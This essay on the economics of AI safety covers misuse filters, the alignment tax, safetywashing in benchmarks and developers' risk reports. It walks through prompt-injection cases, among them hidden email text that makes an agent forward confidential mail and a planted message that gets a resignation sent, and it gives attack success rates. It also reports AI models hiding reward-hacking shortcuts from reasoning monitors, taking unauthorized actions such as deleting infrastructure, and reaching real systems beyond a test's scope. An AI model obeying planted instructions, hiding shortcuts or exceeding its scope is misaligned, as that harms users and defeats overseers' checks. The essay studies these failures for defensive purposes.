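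Misuse filters also don't stop a model from pursuing its own aims. Good filters can therefore lead a company to release a more capable model sooner, while the model's other dangers remain. Dai fears a similar result when companies solve only the problems they understand. Anthropic does use other checks for these dangers. It recently limited its staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring.

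The change resembles the smaller vertical gap between jets, because in both cases a safety improvement allowed a riskier activity. In aviation, however, regulators set the limit and checked whether the equipment met it. Anthropic decides for itself when its filters are good enough, and it loses sales with every delay. It therefore has a strong reason to improve the filters, but also a reason to judge them too generously.

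Outside testers can reduce this conflict of interest. Anthropic has given the evaluation groups METR and SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture access similar to that of its employees, and Amodei wants the law to require outside testing. But *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the company left Britain's AI Security Institute out of pre-release testing for the first time. Losing the institute's help could matter because, in a short test of Fable 5, it made progress toward a universal jailbreak when other outside testers had found none.

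Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objects more broadly to Anthropic's strategy in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He argues that competing to build stronger models while trying to raise the industry's safety standards is a bad trade if even the best company's standards are far too low. Amodei counters that rivals can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and that job candidates and customers push other companies to match its practices. Even if Amodei is right, copying Anthropic's filters helps only if they work well enough for the models they protect. The pause suggests that Anthropic doubted this for its newest models.

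### Other developers and downloadable models

OpenAI also uses a two-stage filter. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast first stage checks whether a conversation is about a dangerous subject such as biology, and if it is, a more expensive model examines it. Anthropic's first stage instead checks for attempts to get around the safeguards. At least two leading developers therefore consider such filters worth their cost.

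These filters work only when people use a model through a company's own service. Anyone who downloads or steals a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run it without the developer's filters. The risk of theft is one reason Anthropic's stricter safeguards include better security. The company also worries that others will train competing models on Fable 5's answers and release them without adequate safeguards. Filtering one company's model therefore gives much less protection once a downloadable model can provide the same dangerous help.

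## Protecting AI agents from hidden instructions

Defenses against prompt injection protect an AI company's own customers, who therefore have a reason to ask for them, whereas misuse filters mostly protect other people. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in a web page, email or document, and an AI agent mistakes it for an instruction from its user. An agent is a language model that can take actions such as clicking links, sending email or buying things. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports that in the first test of the company's browser agent, 23.6% of attacks succeeded when the agent had no special defenses. A year later, a different test found that almost no attacks succeeded against the newest models with all their safeguards, and every paying customer could use the agent.

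### How planted text becomes an order

In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, a user asks an agent to read her recent email and draft replies to meeting requests. One message, apparently from a supplier, contains instructions in white text that she can't see. The agent follows them and forwards every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address while she waits for her drafts.

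The attack can work because a language model receives its user's request and the supplier's email as a single stream of text. Cross (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from content.

Early attacks could be as simple as adding an order for AI agents to a Wikipedia article. As models learned to ignore such orders, attackers began to disguise them as legitimate requests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that looks like a routine message about a company restructuring. It claims that the reader's AI assistant has full authorization to look up an employee's name and address and submit them to an outside site. The attack worked half the time in a test where the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails. Filters that scan for malicious text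 usually miss messages like this, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie.

An attacker also needs the agent to be able to do something harmful. A chatbot that only answers questions can mislead its user, but an agent with access to the user's email can act on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply. The agent followed instructions in a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

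### Why protection makes the product better

An agent saves the most work when it can use a customer's accounts without supervision, which is also when an attack can do the most harm. Early users had to give up some of that convenience. OpenAI advised people using Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent, to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible and to carefully check its requests for confirmation. The pilot version of Anthropic's agent asked permission before it bought or published anything, and it blocked financial websites.

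Suppose an agent saves a customer 60 minutes of clicking, but she spends 40 minutes approving its actions. If a reliable automatic check makes half of those approvals unnecessary, her net saving doubles from 20 minutes to 40. The check is performance-enhancing safety because she would want it just for the time it saves.

Other people won't use such agents at all until they are safer. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert interviewed in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, would love a personal agent but doesn't trust any on the market with his email or bank details. A company that convinced him that its agent was safe would gain a customer, much as in Tsoy's model of buyers who demand safety. Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, was more pessimistic. He expected the whole idea of a browser extension that acts for its user to be "fatally flawed".

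Customers want protection mainly when it causes them little inconvenience. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced a Lockdown Mode with stronger defenses, but *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes it as a feature for the small set of users who might need it.

Buyers also need a way to tell a safe agent from an unsafe one, because a user may never find out that an agent has leaked a file. VentureBeat argues that company security teams can base purchases on the attack rates Anthropic publishes for different uses of its models, and notes that OpenAI and Google had published less detail by early 2026.

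### Attack rates in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's browser tests became harder over time. The first test used 123 prepared cases based on 29 attack scenarios, and the agent acted without asking for permission. The second used an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The third, reported in Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, used stronger attacks from professional testers. The last two tests counted only attacks that reached the model.

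| Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, prepared cases | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025, automated attacker | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| August 2026, professional attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| August 2026, professional attacks | Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| August 2026, professional attacks | Claude Fable 5 | not given | 0.3% |

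These rates don't form a single trend, as Claude Opus 4.5's results show. With the best safeguards of November 2025, it let through 1.4% of attacks in that month's test but 16.7% in the August 2026 test. Stronger attacks were probably the main reason for the increase, though Anthropic had also changed how it ran the model and graded the results. Comparisons within one test are more reliable. In the August 2026 test, attacks succeeded less than a quarter as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.5, even without safeguards.

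The pilot's defenses halved the attack success rate in Anthropic's first test, which used prepared cases. Against the automated attacker, they reduced it only from 13.8% to 10.7% for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.

The recent attack success rates of zero may not last either. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be about 2%. Real attackers will also look for methods that the test left out.

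### Repeated attempts and other developers

Attackers can usually try more than once, since sending another email costs almost nothing. The security firm Gray Swan tested Opus 4.5 with very strong attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of a hundred would succeed more than 99% of the time. So some targets seem to resist repeated attacks, but most did not. In a Gray Swan test of newer models, which allowed 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5.

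An attack's chance of success depends on the agent's task as well as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, no attacks succeeded when the model was writing code. When it controlled a computer through the screen, 17.8% succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With added safeguards, 57.1% still succeeded by the 200th attempt.

In December 2025, OpenAI described the defenses of its Atlas browser. It had trained a language model to attack the browser's agent, using a simulator in which the attacker could rehearse and improve each attempt, and then trained the agent to resist the attacks that worked. OpenAI gave no success rate for Atlas, and it wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

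OpenAI later published attack success rates for its GPT-5.6 models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into a chat succeeded against the version called Sol. Attacks hidden in outside content, the kind that threatens agents, succeeded 2.94% to 3.77% of the time on average, depending on the version. The direct rate probably understates the risk, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.6 using GPT-Red, the automated attacker that produced those direct attacks. Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of hidden attacks, so about 2.9% succeeded. These tests cover different tasks and attackers from Anthropic's, so they can't show whose agent is safer.

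These rates don't include ordinary software faults. VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* describes a bug that let attackers send Claude instructions as though the user had typed them, so even a model that obeys only its user would have followed them. Anthropic fixed the bug in January 2026, about three weeks after researchers reported it.

### Wider release and the number of attacks

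Anthropic widened access to its browser agent as its defenses improved. It began with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan in August 2025, opened a beta to everyone on that plan in November and to all paying customers in December, and made the agent generally available in August 2026. Anthropic says its defenses gave it the confidence to take the last step. It also used part of the safety gain to make the agent more convenient, by letting Claude act without asking for approval each time. A separate classifier now compares each action with the user's request and blocks those that don't match.

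OpenAI's Dots are agents that work continuously for a user. Each has its own computer and can browse, send email and make purchases through the accounts the user connects. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before Dots act. Dots appeared in September 2026, less than a day after OpenAI delayed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*.

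In December OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan, and to Europe. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been waiting mainly for cheaper computing. OpenAI also said that early users had helped make Dots more reliable, but it did not link the wider release to a lower attack rate. Such products may need better protection even if it doesn't determine when companies release them.

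A lower attack rate can coincide with more successful attacks, because

successful attacks = users × attacks per user × success rate

The figures in this table are hypothetical.

| | Limited release | Wide release |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Attacks each user's agent meets in a year | 5 | 5 |
| Success rate | 10% | 1% |
| Successful attacks in a year | 5,000 | 10,000 |

The attack success rate falls tenfold but use rises twentyfold, so the number of successful attacks doubles. Each user is still ten times safer, and 190,000 more people benefit from an agent. A twentyfold rise is modest for a product that starts with a small pilot. Anthropic's pilot had 1,000 users, so a rise of that size would bring it to only 20,000.

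The total could also grow faster than use. A popular agent with access to bank accounts is a more attractive target. If each user's agent faced twice as many attacks, the total would be 20,000. Each successful attack could do more damage, since an agent that can pay bills can lose money as well as data.

On the other hand, the new users might otherwise have chosen a less secure agent. If all 190,000 would have used a competitor's product on which 10% of attacks succeed, the wide release would prevent 85,500 successful attacks a year. Anthropic made a related argument when it began its pilot, noting that other browser agents were already appearing.

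Customers who consider only their own losses would pay for too little protection, because an attack on one customer's agent could spread to other people's agents. Cross reports that OpenAI's testers, working in simulated environments, found injections that made agents copy the attack into email replies, files and Slack messages. Railroads that bought air brakes for their freight cars were in a similar position, since much of the benefit went to other companies.

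### Protection against the agent's own aims

Kovetz worries that agents could fall for attacks and also that they could go beyond what their users asked. Training an agent to ignore instructions from strangers does little to stop it from going beyond its user's request, because no stranger is involved.

A model can resist hidden instructions and still take actions its users have not authorized. Training made GPT-5.6 highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks, but NeuralTrust reports that the Sol version took unauthorized actions more often than GPT-5.5 did. These included deleting infrastructure and moving login credentials. OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. Anthropic published near-zero injection rates in August 2026, but in its *System Card* (2026) the following month, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater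 uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behavior in cybersecurity tests.

Checks on actions can help with both problems. If a user asks for an out-of-office reply and the agent tries to send a resignation letter, a classifier that compares the action with the request can block it, whether the idea came from a planted email or from the agent itself. Limits on which accounts an agent can use also apply in either case.

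Such checks are weaker against a model that deliberately pursues its own aims, because its harmful actions can appear to fit the request. An agent asked to write software could add a hidden security hole while every step looked like ordinary programming. A capable model might also learn which actions the classifier allows. Customers will push companies to fix an agent that deletes their files, but they can't ask for protection from aims they don't know about.

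## How to tell which kind a technique belongs to

Researchers can classify a technique by measuring its effects on cost, safety and product quality. If it lowers the cost of reaching a fixed safety level, it is a cost reduction. If it raises the best safety level that developers reach as they spend more, it is an effectiveness gain. If the product is better with the technique than without it, the technique is performance-enhancing. A technique can belong to more than one kind, and its classification can change with the baseline, the version that researchers compare it with.

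### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory has a new technique for making a model refuse dangerous requests. Nobody can directly observe the probability of a disaster, so the laboratory counts how many test attacks the model resists. The figures in this example are invented.

| Spending on safety | Attacks resisted with the old method | Attacks resisted with the new technique |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 80% | 88% |
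| $2 million | 90% | 95% |
| $4 million | 95% | 98% |
| $8 million | 96% | 99% |
| $16 million | 96% | 99% |

Resisting 95% of attacks costs $4 million with the old method and $2 million with the new technique, so the technique is a cost reduction. It is also an effectiveness gain, because the old method levels off at 96% and the new technique at 99%.

For the third measurement, users rate three versions of the model. The version with no protection scores 80. At 95% resistance, the version using the old method scores 74 and the one using the new technique scores 77. The new technique fails this measurement because a developer with no interest in safety would get a better product by leaving it out.

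That conclusion changes if the baseline is the old method, because the new technique then improves the product by three points. A developer that already protects its model would switch just to please its users. The unprotected version is the right baseline for predicting what a careless developer will do, while the old method is the right one for a developer that would protect its model anyway. A company could truthfully advertise the technique as an improvement for users without saying which baseline it used.

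The second measurement can mislead if spending stops too soon. A laboratory that spent only $2 million on each method would see 90% resistance with the old one and 95% with the new one. It might announce an effectiveness gain, although another $2 million would have taken the old method to 95%. To find the old method's ceiling, researchers have to keep spending more on it until it stops improving. Even then, someone may later find a better version of it.

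High safety levels are also hard to tell apart. Suppose the laboratory tries 100 attacks on each version, and four succeed against the old method and one against the new technique. If the two were equally good, five successes would split at least that unevenly by chance more than a third of the time. The laboratory would need many more attacks to show that the ceiling had risen from 96% to 99%.

The first measurement requires two equally safe methods, which few published comparisons have. One exception is Anthropic's two-stage filter, which cut computation by more than a factor of five while attackers succeeded about as often as before.

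### Reasoning lost through safety training

Researchers have published more on the third measurement. They usually report it as an alignment tax, comparing the model after safety training with the same model just before it, as *SAVeR²* (2026) does.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured this loss in models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They started with s1.1, a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had made by further training an ordinary chat model to reason. They then trained it to refuse harmful questions, using 1,000 examples of one of two types. In the first type, a short, fixed piece of reasoning leads to a flat refusal. In the second, the model reasons at length about the question. The table gives the average score on three science and mathematics tests, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that drew a harmful answer.

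| Model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training and long refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Compared with the reasoning model, the version with short refusals scores 30.9 points lower on reasoning, and the version with long refusals scores 7.1 points lower. Compared with the original chat model, the version with long refusals scores 15.6 points higher on reasoning but gives harmful answers almost twice as often. The choice of baseline therefore determines whether this version counts as a safety gain with some loss of ability or a capability gain with some loss of safety.

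Safety training took 10 minutes with the short refusals and 15 with the long ones, on eight powerful chips. Nearly all of the downside was lost performance, which a budget would not include. We can't tell from these times which method needs less training to reach a given level of safety, because the two methods reached very different levels.

The exact losses are uncertain. One of the three tests has only 30 problems, so the ten-point drop with the long refusals amounts to three problems. The test of harm is also imprecise, since one of the questions that Huang and colleagues treat as harmful asks for the "f word" in Spanish. The pattern also varied between models. With the long refusals, a model called LIMO lost eight points on the science test and gave slightly more harmful answers. A DeepSeek model lost only one point, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had written the examples.

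Other teams have tried to avoid the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. It also cites a finding that shorter reasoning in the safety examples can better balance safety and reasoning, which doesn't fit well with the heavy losses from Huang's short refusals. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that such methods reduce the loss but still leave a slight one.

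### Predicting the tax from a model's internal directions

In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) proposes a way to predict these losses before any safety training. A language model's internal state at each layer is a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Young assumes that moving the point in one direction makes the model safer, and that moving it in another makes the model better at a particular task. The loss on that task then depends on the angle between the two directions.

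Safety training can move the point only a limited distance, because developers penalize large changes to a model. The greatest possible safety gain is

S = C · cos α + sin α · √(B² − C²)

where S is the safety gain, C is the change in capability, α is the angle between the two directions and B is the distance that training may move the point. Plotted for every value of C, this frontier is part of an ellipse. The table gives some results with B set to 1.

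| Angle between safety and capability | Best safety gain with capability unchanged | Change in capability if training aims only at safety | Young's tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.87 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.87 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 180° | 0 | −1 | 1 |

At 90° the two directions are independent, and the developer can gain all the available safety without losing capability. At 120° a developer that pursues only safety gains 1 unit of safety and loses half a unit of capability. If it accepts a safety gain of 0.87 instead, it loses no capability. So when the conflict is moderate, giving up a little safety can preserve a lot of performance.

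Young's tax rate is the square of cos α, where α is the angle between the safety and capability directions. With several capabilities, it is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the space spanned by the capability directions. At 0° the formula reduces to S = C, so safety and capability rise together, and the conflict is at 180°. Young instead treats an angle near zero as the hardest case, in which any gain in safety requires a loss of capability. Squaring removes the sign, so the tax rate is the same at 60°, where safety training also improves the product, as at 120°, where it makes the product worse. To separate performance-enhancing safety from costly safety, researchers need the sign of cos α as well as the tax rate.

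The theory suggests removing from each training step whatever would change the capabilities worth keeping. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* tests such a method on a 7-billion-parameter model. Ordinary safety training raised the model's score for resisting harmful requests from 44.8 to 90.5 but lowered its score for following instructions from 64.3 to 57.3. When the researchers protected one direction, found using examples of truthful answers, the scores were 86.1 and 62.9. The model kept about nine-tenths of the safety gain and avoided about four-fifths of the loss in instruction following. Protecting a direction based on helpful answers instead raised the instruction score only to 58.0, so the benefit depends heavily on which direction researchers protect.

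### The part of the tax that shrinks with size

Young divides the tax into two parts. A model has to represent more ideas than it has dimensions, so even unrelated ideas overlap slightly. Larger models have more room, which reduces this accidental overlap. If the unrelated capabilities point in random directions, then on average

tax rate ≈ irreducible part + unrelated capabilities ÷ dimensions

For example, 50 unrelated capabilities add 0.05 to the tax rate in a model with 1,000 dimensions, but only 0.005 in one with 10,000. This part of the tax rate shrinks only if the number of dimensions grows faster than the number of unrelated capabilities.

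The irreducible part comes from tasks that need the same skills as the behavior developers want to prevent. Young's example is persuasive writing. Persuasive and manipulative writers both have to understand what readers believe and which appeals will move them, so no increase in size would separate the two skills. Advanced chemistry and knowledge of how to make dangerous compounds may overlap in the same way.

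Young suggests measuring the tax on a given task in models of increasing size to find out which part matters. If the tax keeps falling, the overlap is accidental, and if it levels off, the conflict is in the task itself.

Young reports no new experiments but shows that earlier results fit the theory. In one, a training method that avoids capability directions lowered scores by less than 1% on most tests, with larger drops in mathematics and programming. In another, safety training that changed only a few directions kept capabilities within 1% of their original level, while the theory predicts a disturbance of about 0.2%. Young accepts that these fits are not evidence for the theory, because any theory with an adjustable amount of conflict would also fit them. The effect of model size is also less clear in practice. Anthropic found that only its smaller models lost ability after RLHF, but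 InstructGPT, which was larger than any of them, scored lower on several tests.

The theory also describes only small changes to a model and only its average behavior, so it doesn't cover an attacker who searches for the worst case. It also can't show that developers have chosen the right safety direction. If the direction represents polite refusals and the danger comes from something else, the tax may be low because the training does little for safety.

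### Benchmarks that rise with capability

The first two measurements depend on a safety score, and many such scores mostly measure general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 12 capability tests into one score for each of 26 chat models and checked whether models with higher scores also did better on common safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% means the capability and safety rankings are identical, and −100% means they are exactly reversed.

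| What the safety benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognizing everyday moral wrongs (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Treating groups of people equally (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
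| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks rose with capability. The capability tests had an average correlation of only 67.5% with one another, so the first three benchmarks in the table behave like ordinary capability tests. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a general improvement as progress in safety.

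When more capable models tend to score higher on a safety benchmark, a higher score alone doesn't show whether safety or capability has advanced. Suppose a company's new model scores 80 on a truthfulness test and its old one scored 70. If other models as capable as the new one usually score 78, the company's safety work may account for only two of the ten points. To measure the effect of that work properly, researchers have to test the same model with and without it.

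How researchers score a property can matter as much as the property itself. Ren and colleagues used two measures of whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a test of general knowledge, because it also rewards correct answers. The other measure doesn't reward them, and its correlation was only 20.1%. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing techniques on a single model.

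A property with a high correlation can still matter for safety. Ren and colleagues accept that a model that knows more may cause fewer accidents, but they argue that safety researchers should leave such problems to general progress and work on those that remain or get worse as models improve. The bottom rows of the table show problems that got worse. More capable models agreed with their users more and knew more that could help someone make a weapon.

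Results from more recent benchmarks of AI agents are mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models choose harmful actions, finds a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and safety, where 1 is a perfect match. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, and found that the correlation with capability depended on the benchmark, the scoring rule and the models included. More knowledgeable models were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 among 21 models. Among 40 models it was only −0.16, which could be due to chance. The correlations that Ren and colleagues found in 2024 may therefore not hold for current models.

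Some of these benchmarks also give models high scores for the wrong reasons. R-Judge asks a model to label records of an agent's behavior as safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on its main metric, higher than five of the 21 real models. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, was the safest of 18 models by that measure, but it was among the worst at resisting hidden instructions. Its safety ranking may partly reflect tasks it attempted but could not finish.

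### Shortcuts that a model stopped mentioning

A safety score can improve while the model's behavior gets worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn a high score without doing the task properly, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

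Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more detail from the full safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The 61% figure is for words associated with shortcuts in the model's reasoning. Signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the result for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start would be as follows.

| | Start of training | End of training |
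|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

The penalty mainly taught the model to stop mentioning what it did, and hidden shortcuts roughly quadrupled. A lab that judged safety by the words in the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement at almost no cost, and might have classed the penalty as a cost reduction.

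In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. This was a small run that Google did not use for any released model, so the figures may not apply to larger ones. Google discovered the problem because it also checked the solutions for shortcuts, rather than relying only on the model's reasoning. Dragan and Popa present the result as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

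### How developers will spend the gain

Even accurate laboratory measurements can't show what developers will do with a technique, because the results would be the same whatever they chose. In the worked example, a developer that spends $4 million and resists 95% of attacks could adopt the new technique, spend the same amount and resist 98%. It could also save $2 million and stay at 95%. Or it could release a more capable model that is harder to protect, which would use up the whole gain.

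Anti-lock brakes did well on the test track, but only crash records showed that they had little effect on fatal crashes. The equivalent records for AI would show whether a company released stronger models, gave more people access or cut its safety budget after adopting a technique.

Such records would be harder to interpret than crash data. Carmakers sold the same cars with and without anti-lock brakes, but an AI company decides only once whether to release a particular model, and nobody can observe what it would have decided without the technique.

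## When no available method makes AI safe enough

If the best known method can't make a system safe enough, making that method cheaper won't help. The formula from the earlier model of a single developer explains why:

safety level = a − c/V

Here a is the safety ceiling, c is the price of safety effort and V is the value the developer places on avoiding disaster. If c were zero, the developer would reach the ceiling but could go no higher. When the ceiling is below the level of safety people would accept, the developer has to wait for an effectiveness gain or build a weaker system that is easier to make safe.

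In the opposite case, a good method exists but developers use too little of it because it is expensive. The table compares the two cases using invented figures. Suppose the lowest acceptable safety level is 0.95, although preventing a real catastrophe would require a much higher level.

| | Low ceiling | High price |
|---|---|---|
| Safety ceiling (a) | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Price of effort divided by the value of avoiding disaster (c/V) | 0.01 | 0.20 |
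| Safety level at the start | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| After a 90% cut in price | 0.899 | 0.97 |
| After raising the ceiling to 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.799 |

The developer with expensive methods is less safe at the start, but making safety effort cheaper solves its problem. The other developer already buys nearly all the safety available, so a price cut raises its safety by less than one percentage point. We therefore can't decide which kind of research to fund from a low safety level alone. We also need to know whether more spending would still make the system safer.

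### Low risk from limited models

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, provides the best recent evidence about how safe available methods can make AI. It examines Anthropic's argument that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing harmful aims of their own. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

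Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on several layers of protection. It argues that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", which would let them do harm unnoticed. It also considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, undetected misalignment affecting all its behavior. The company thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to mitigate the catastrophic harm from such a model.

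Risk can depend heavily on the capability layer. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that a model has hidden harmful aims, a 2% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. The risk is 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.5, or one in 2,000. If a stronger successor has an 80% chance of being able to cause the catastrophe, the risk rises to one in 50, even though the training and safeguards are as good as before. If they were already the best known, the safety ceiling has fallen from 99.95% to 98%. To return to the old risk, the other two layers would together have to cut the risk by a factor of 40.

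AI models' limited capabilities are becoming a weaker layer of protection. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR based its judgment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 partly on their limited capabilities, and Anthropic has since released much stronger models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that by mid-July the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold for automating AI research, though METR still considered the catastrophic risk low. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly as last year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the remaining limits are also becoming harder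 to measure.

For much stronger models, then, nobody has shown that known methods are good enough. That doesn't prove they aren't, since a future model might be well aligned even if its developer had no convincing way to prove it. The October review was also "relatively lightweight", because METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR kept all its conclusions.

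The review also gives some reason to think that Anthropic was below the ceiling. After seeing examples that the company left out of its public report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Better monitoring may therefore already have been possible if the company had accepted the tradeoffs. Carelessness can also keep a developer below the ceiling. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, notes that the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

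The main obstacle may differ between dangers. Misuse filters have become both cheaper and harder to get past, so for many current models cost is no longer the main obstacle to using them. For hidden misalignment in stronger models, the greater worry is that even the best available methods may not work well enough. Training sets a model's behavior by automatically adjusting an enormous number of parameters, which nobody can check as a programmer checks lines of code. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic looks good to someone who thinks its approaches can solve the remaining problems with enough care and competence. If the problems go well beyond those approaches, Mowshowitz thinks the outlook is grim for everyone.

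### Paying heavily for a few actions

The usual objection to very expensive safety methods is that a company using them would lose to competitors that don't. This assumes that the company has to pay for the method every time its AI does anything. If it can reserve the method for the few actions that could cause a catastrophe, then

added cost = share of actions treated × (cost multiple − 1)

A method that makes an action 100 times as expensive, used on 0.1% of actions, adds about 10% to total cost (0.001 × 99). A company might accept that, especially if the method would also protect it from its own worst accidents. Researchers would then have good reason to raise the highest achievable level of safety, even with methods that look far too expensive.

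The extra money could pay for many more checks on each action, or for a separate, heavily vetted model built to be easy to understand. Some priorities are fairly obvious. Work on the next frontier model deserves more care than most programming, and moving a large company's main database deserves more than moving a copy on someone's laptop. Governments could require approved agents for the most sensitive decisions in AI development.

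The savings depend on identifying the dangerous actions in advance. In the next table, 0.1% of actions are dangerous, and the expensive method costs 100 times as much and removes all the danger from any action it handles.

| Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions flagged | Added cost | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10% | 0% |
| 10% | None | 9% | 10% |
| 10% | 1% | 108% | 10% |
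| 1% | 5% | 504% | 1% |

Harmless actions are so common that wrongly flagging 1% of them more than doubles the cost of the whole system. And if the screen misses a tenth of the dangerous actions, the risk can fall at most tenfold, however good the expensive method is.

A developer can misjudge where the danger is. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. A rule that reserved expensive checks for models with internet access would not have covered these tests, because Anthropic believed the models were offline.

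A broader rule would have worked better. All four incidents came from tests in which models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards tried to break into systems, so a list of dangerous activities could easily have included such tests. It could just as easily have included the hacking test described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), for which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organizations.

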